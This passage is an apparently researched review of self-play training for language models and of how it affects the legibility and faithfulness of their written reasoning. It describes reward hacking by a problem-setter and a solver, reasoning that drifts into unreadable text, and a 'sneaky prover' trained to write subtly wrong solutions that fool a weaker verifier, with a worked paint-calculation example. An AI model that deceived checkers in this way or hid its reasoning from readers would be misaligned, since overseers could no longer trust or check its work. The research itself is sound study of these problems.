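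The loops provide less formal but harder examples. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, each from KataGo's last chance to win. Their Go expert had identified moves that would save the game. They gave KataGo a billion visits for each position, and it chose a losing move in all five.

Researchers who know the correct answer can still check only whether the move was right, and a network can find the right move for the wrong reason. They can reduce the risk of being misled by changing one feature at a time, for example by swapping the sizes of two endgame areas or opening a loop with a single stone. They can then calculate the new answer, and a good explanation should predict whether the program's move will change with it.

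## Self-play between language models

Language models begin self-play with two things AlphaZero lacked, though the training may not preserve either. Their networks have already been trained on human concepts, because they first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, whereas AlphaZero's network started from random weights. They can also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, which produces text that looks like an explanation of every move.

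### Playing games and setting problems

In one common design, a model plays games against itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. On each turn the model writes its reasoning and then an action. A program extracts the action, updates the game and hands the new position to the same model in the other role. The only reward, R, comes at the end and is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the model wrote more or less likely, in proportion to

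R − b

where b is a running average of R for that game and role. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. For the second player, who averages −0.3, a win counts as 1.3 and a loss as −0.7.

Training gives the model's written reasoning the same credit as its action. If the model writes that it is blocking a threat that doesn't exist, and then wins, training makes both the false sentence and the move more likely.

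SPIRAL improved reasoning outside the games. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests of mathematics and other subjects. Supervised training on 25,000 games played by a larger model reached only 39.7%. The model's win rate against its own recent versions stayed between 50.9% and 52.3%, so, like a GAN's loss, it was a poor measure of how much the model had learned.

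In the other common design, the model writes its own problems. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) prompts one model to act as both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers. The Solver earns reward for answers that score above the average for their instruction, and the Challenger earns reward for instructions whose average is below the overall average. Suppose the answers to one instruction score 4 and 6, and the answers to another score 1 and 3. The averages are 5 and 2, and the overall average is 3.5, so the Challenger gets −1.5 for the first instruction and +1.5 for the second.

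The Challenger could earn a high reward by writing nonsensical instructions, since nobody can answer them well. Kuba and colleagues penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, partly to prevent this. Jacob and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to keep Diplomacy agents close to human play.

Even with the penalty, some runs decayed into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense", and with one reward model the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped. They fixed this by having the original model score each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the user would understand the response. Both players received this score as part of their reward, so the game was no longer purely competitive. On a test of following instructions, the resulting model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, with ties counted separately,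 while a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions did so in 40.9%.

Newer systems reward the problem-setter differently. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes whole training environments as Python programs, each with a hint, and then tries to solve them. The problem-setter's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it. If the solver completes a task 90% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, the reward is 0.5. An impossible task gets no reward because the hint doesn't help. This removes the incentive to write nonsense tasks, and people can read the program and the hint. The solver's reasoning still affects the reward only through its results. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best method with fixed environments.

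*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded SPIRAL's three games to 29 families with 336 variants. A second language model independently writes a second version of each new game's program from the written rules, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions disagree. The researchers' model first imitates a larger model's self-play and then plays against itself. Imitation raised its average score on 13 tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play added another 2.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from supervised training on self-play games, as with Leela's strongest networks.

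### Rewards that ignore the reasoning

A reward for winning doesn't require the model's words to mean what they say. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make the corresponding argument precise for models that earn a reward only for a correct final answer. The expected reward on a question is

sum over all chains of thought of (probability of the chain) × (probability of the right answer after it)

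Suppose one model reasons in plain English and another in a private code, and both reach the right answer 90% of the time. Both have an expected reward of 0.9, so the reward does not favor English. Supervised training on written English solutions does favor it, because the words of the solution are part of the target.

Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's text. They prove that rewarding answers alone permits unlimited drift, while supervised training keeps it below a fixed bound. The proof doesn't establish how much drift usually occurs. In their experiments, models drifted further under reinforcement learning than under supervised training on tasks that the starting model couldn't already do. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also developed different language, much as separately trained Hanabi agents developed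 different conventions.

They also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may mean accepting lower performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because it is about how closely text matches what people would write, not whether people can read it. By their definition, a model that became completely certain of its correct answers would drift without limit even if it explained each one in perfect English, because human writers sometimes give other answers.

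None of this requires an opponent, so the tendency toward less readable text isn't specific to self-play. But the same reasoning should apply to SPIRAL, because the program uses only the action to continue the game.

Conversation between players can affect the result of a game even when the content of their words doesn't matter. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes self-play in a game where crewmates discuss and vote on which player is a hidden imposter. In one failed strategy, only the imposter spoke, and everyone voted out whoever had spoken. This strategy won nearly every game in the first round of self-play, but would fail as soon as an imposter knew about it. Explaining the vote by what the imposter said would have been wrong.

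When the penalty for leaving natural language was too weak, all the models trained by reinforcement learning produced random text in discussions after a few rounds. They also stopped improving, so their language had probably broken down rather than become an efficient private code like the one Kottur and colleagues' agents invented.

A model's written reasoning can also disappear during self-play. When SPIRAL was run without the separate running averages for each role, chains of thought shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the model often output only its action. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable updates. With the averages, the chains stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters, but their length doesn't show that they were readable or that the model relied on them.

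Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how readable or faithful a language model's reasoning is before and after self-play. The SPIRAL study comes closest. It used GPT-4.1 to count types of reasoning, and found that late in training, 78% of the sampled games contained an expected-value calculation and 72% considered cases one by one. In one example from Kuhn poker, the model has a jack, faces a bet, and writes that it should fold because calling would certainly lose 2 chips and folding would lose 1. Anyone can check this reason, but counting types of reasoning doesn't show whether the reason led to the move. To test that, researchers could change the numbers partway through the model's reasoning and see whether it still folds.

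*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) measured the legibility of reasoning under kinds of reinforcement learning other than self-play, using ratings from another language model. Training for correct answers alone lowered the average rating by 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness alone raised it by 1.5. The decline is small, and a language model may find text readable that a person wouldn't.

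### Learning tic-tac-toe from computed answers

Self-play might also change the concepts inside a language model. A study without self-play gives some idea of what reinforcement learning does by itself. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models on tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions. A program computed the best moves in every position, and the models earned a reward for choosing one of them. After training, the models chose a best move in 27–76% of positions, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0.4–8.0% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format.

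Probes on a middle layer of the best-performing model scored almost the same before and after training. Even before training, they perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Their scores for strategic situations, such as having to block, and for the board's symmetry changed by no more than 0.005. Training did change which features dominated. Nagar and Tan used t-SNE to reduce the activations to a few dimensions and measured how clearly the main dimension separated different kinds of board. The separation by turn became 17 times weaker, while the separation by stage of the game became 8.5 times stronger. These factors are only rough because t-SNE distorts distances.

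The most visible change, a new pattern in the model's middle layers, also wasn't shown to affect its choice of move. Nagar and Tan patched activations between 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. After patching at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Explaining the model's improvement by the new pattern would therefore describe a real change but probably not the cause of its moves.

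Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the models rely more on information explicit in the prompt. The models' behaviour partly supports this, because they chose corresponding moves on rotated or reflected boards only a little over half the time. But the researchers tested only seven ideas about what the models might represent. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning, so they could have missed concepts that appear only during writing.

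SPIRAL also used tic-tac-toe, so a matched comparison would be fairly easy. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the game, one by self-play and the other on computed best moves, then run the same probes and patches on both. If the same features dominated in both copies, self-play would not explain their dominance.

### Rewarding solutions that others can check

Competition can also make a network's messages more meaningful. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between a powerful prover and a weaker verifier. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to get it to answer yes even when the right answer is no. In one example, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned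 to check that spot. If there was no blue plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier rejected it.

The prover's message became useful because it could be a lie. Verifiers that had trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

The outcome also depends on the order in which the two networks commit to their strategies and see the problem. Among the eight orders that Anil and colleagues compared, an equilibrium guarantees reliable proofs only if the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send nothing informative. If both commit at once, they can get stuck at an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

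Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. Both players were GPT-4-type models, and in the main experiment the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
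2. The prover practised two roles against that verifier. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role it tried to write incorrect ones that the verifier would accept.

Both models then went back to their starting weights, and only the larger collection of solutions carried over, so a misleading solution that the verifier accepted in one round became a training example in the next.

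Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 1. The top solution earns 3 − 1 = 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. None of the others earns a positive reward even if it is correct, because none scored above average, and the two that scored 0 earn −1. The prover therefore has to be right and convincing to earn a positive reward. In the sneaky role, the top solution earns 2 if it is wrong and −2 if it is correct.

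The researchers tested readability by giving 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. For comparison, they trained another copy of the prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these as when judging less optimised solutions. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds, and by the end these were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths.

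The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one late example, it divides 1,150 square feet of wall by the 400 that a gallon of paint covers, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution is sound. People seemed to find such solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result.

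The helpful prover's solutions were easier to read, but its accuracy improved about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. They avoid the tax by training one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. In their smaller experiment, the solver got 57.0% of answers right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary prover-verifier game. Some of the gap may arise because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people.

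When the work is split, the rewritten solution has to give the solver's answer, but it doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues likewise separate legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, from an account of how the model reached it. A proof that anyone can check may be enough for a maths problem, but it is less useful for working out how the model would handle a different problem.

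The game also worked only under certain conditions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers with unreadable solutions. In another version, the prover had no roles and was rewarded only by the verifier's score. People did not get better at judging its solutions, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot. All the tests used grade-school problems with known answers.

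SPIRAL and the prover-verifier games both train language models by competition, but only the prover-verifier games reward text that another model can check. The reward therefore matters as well as the competition. Researchers could test this by training two copies of SPIRAL's model on the same games, rewarding one only for winning and the other also for reasoning that a smaller model can check. If people could follow the second copy's reasoning but not the first's, the difference would come from the reward, since both copies trained by self-play.
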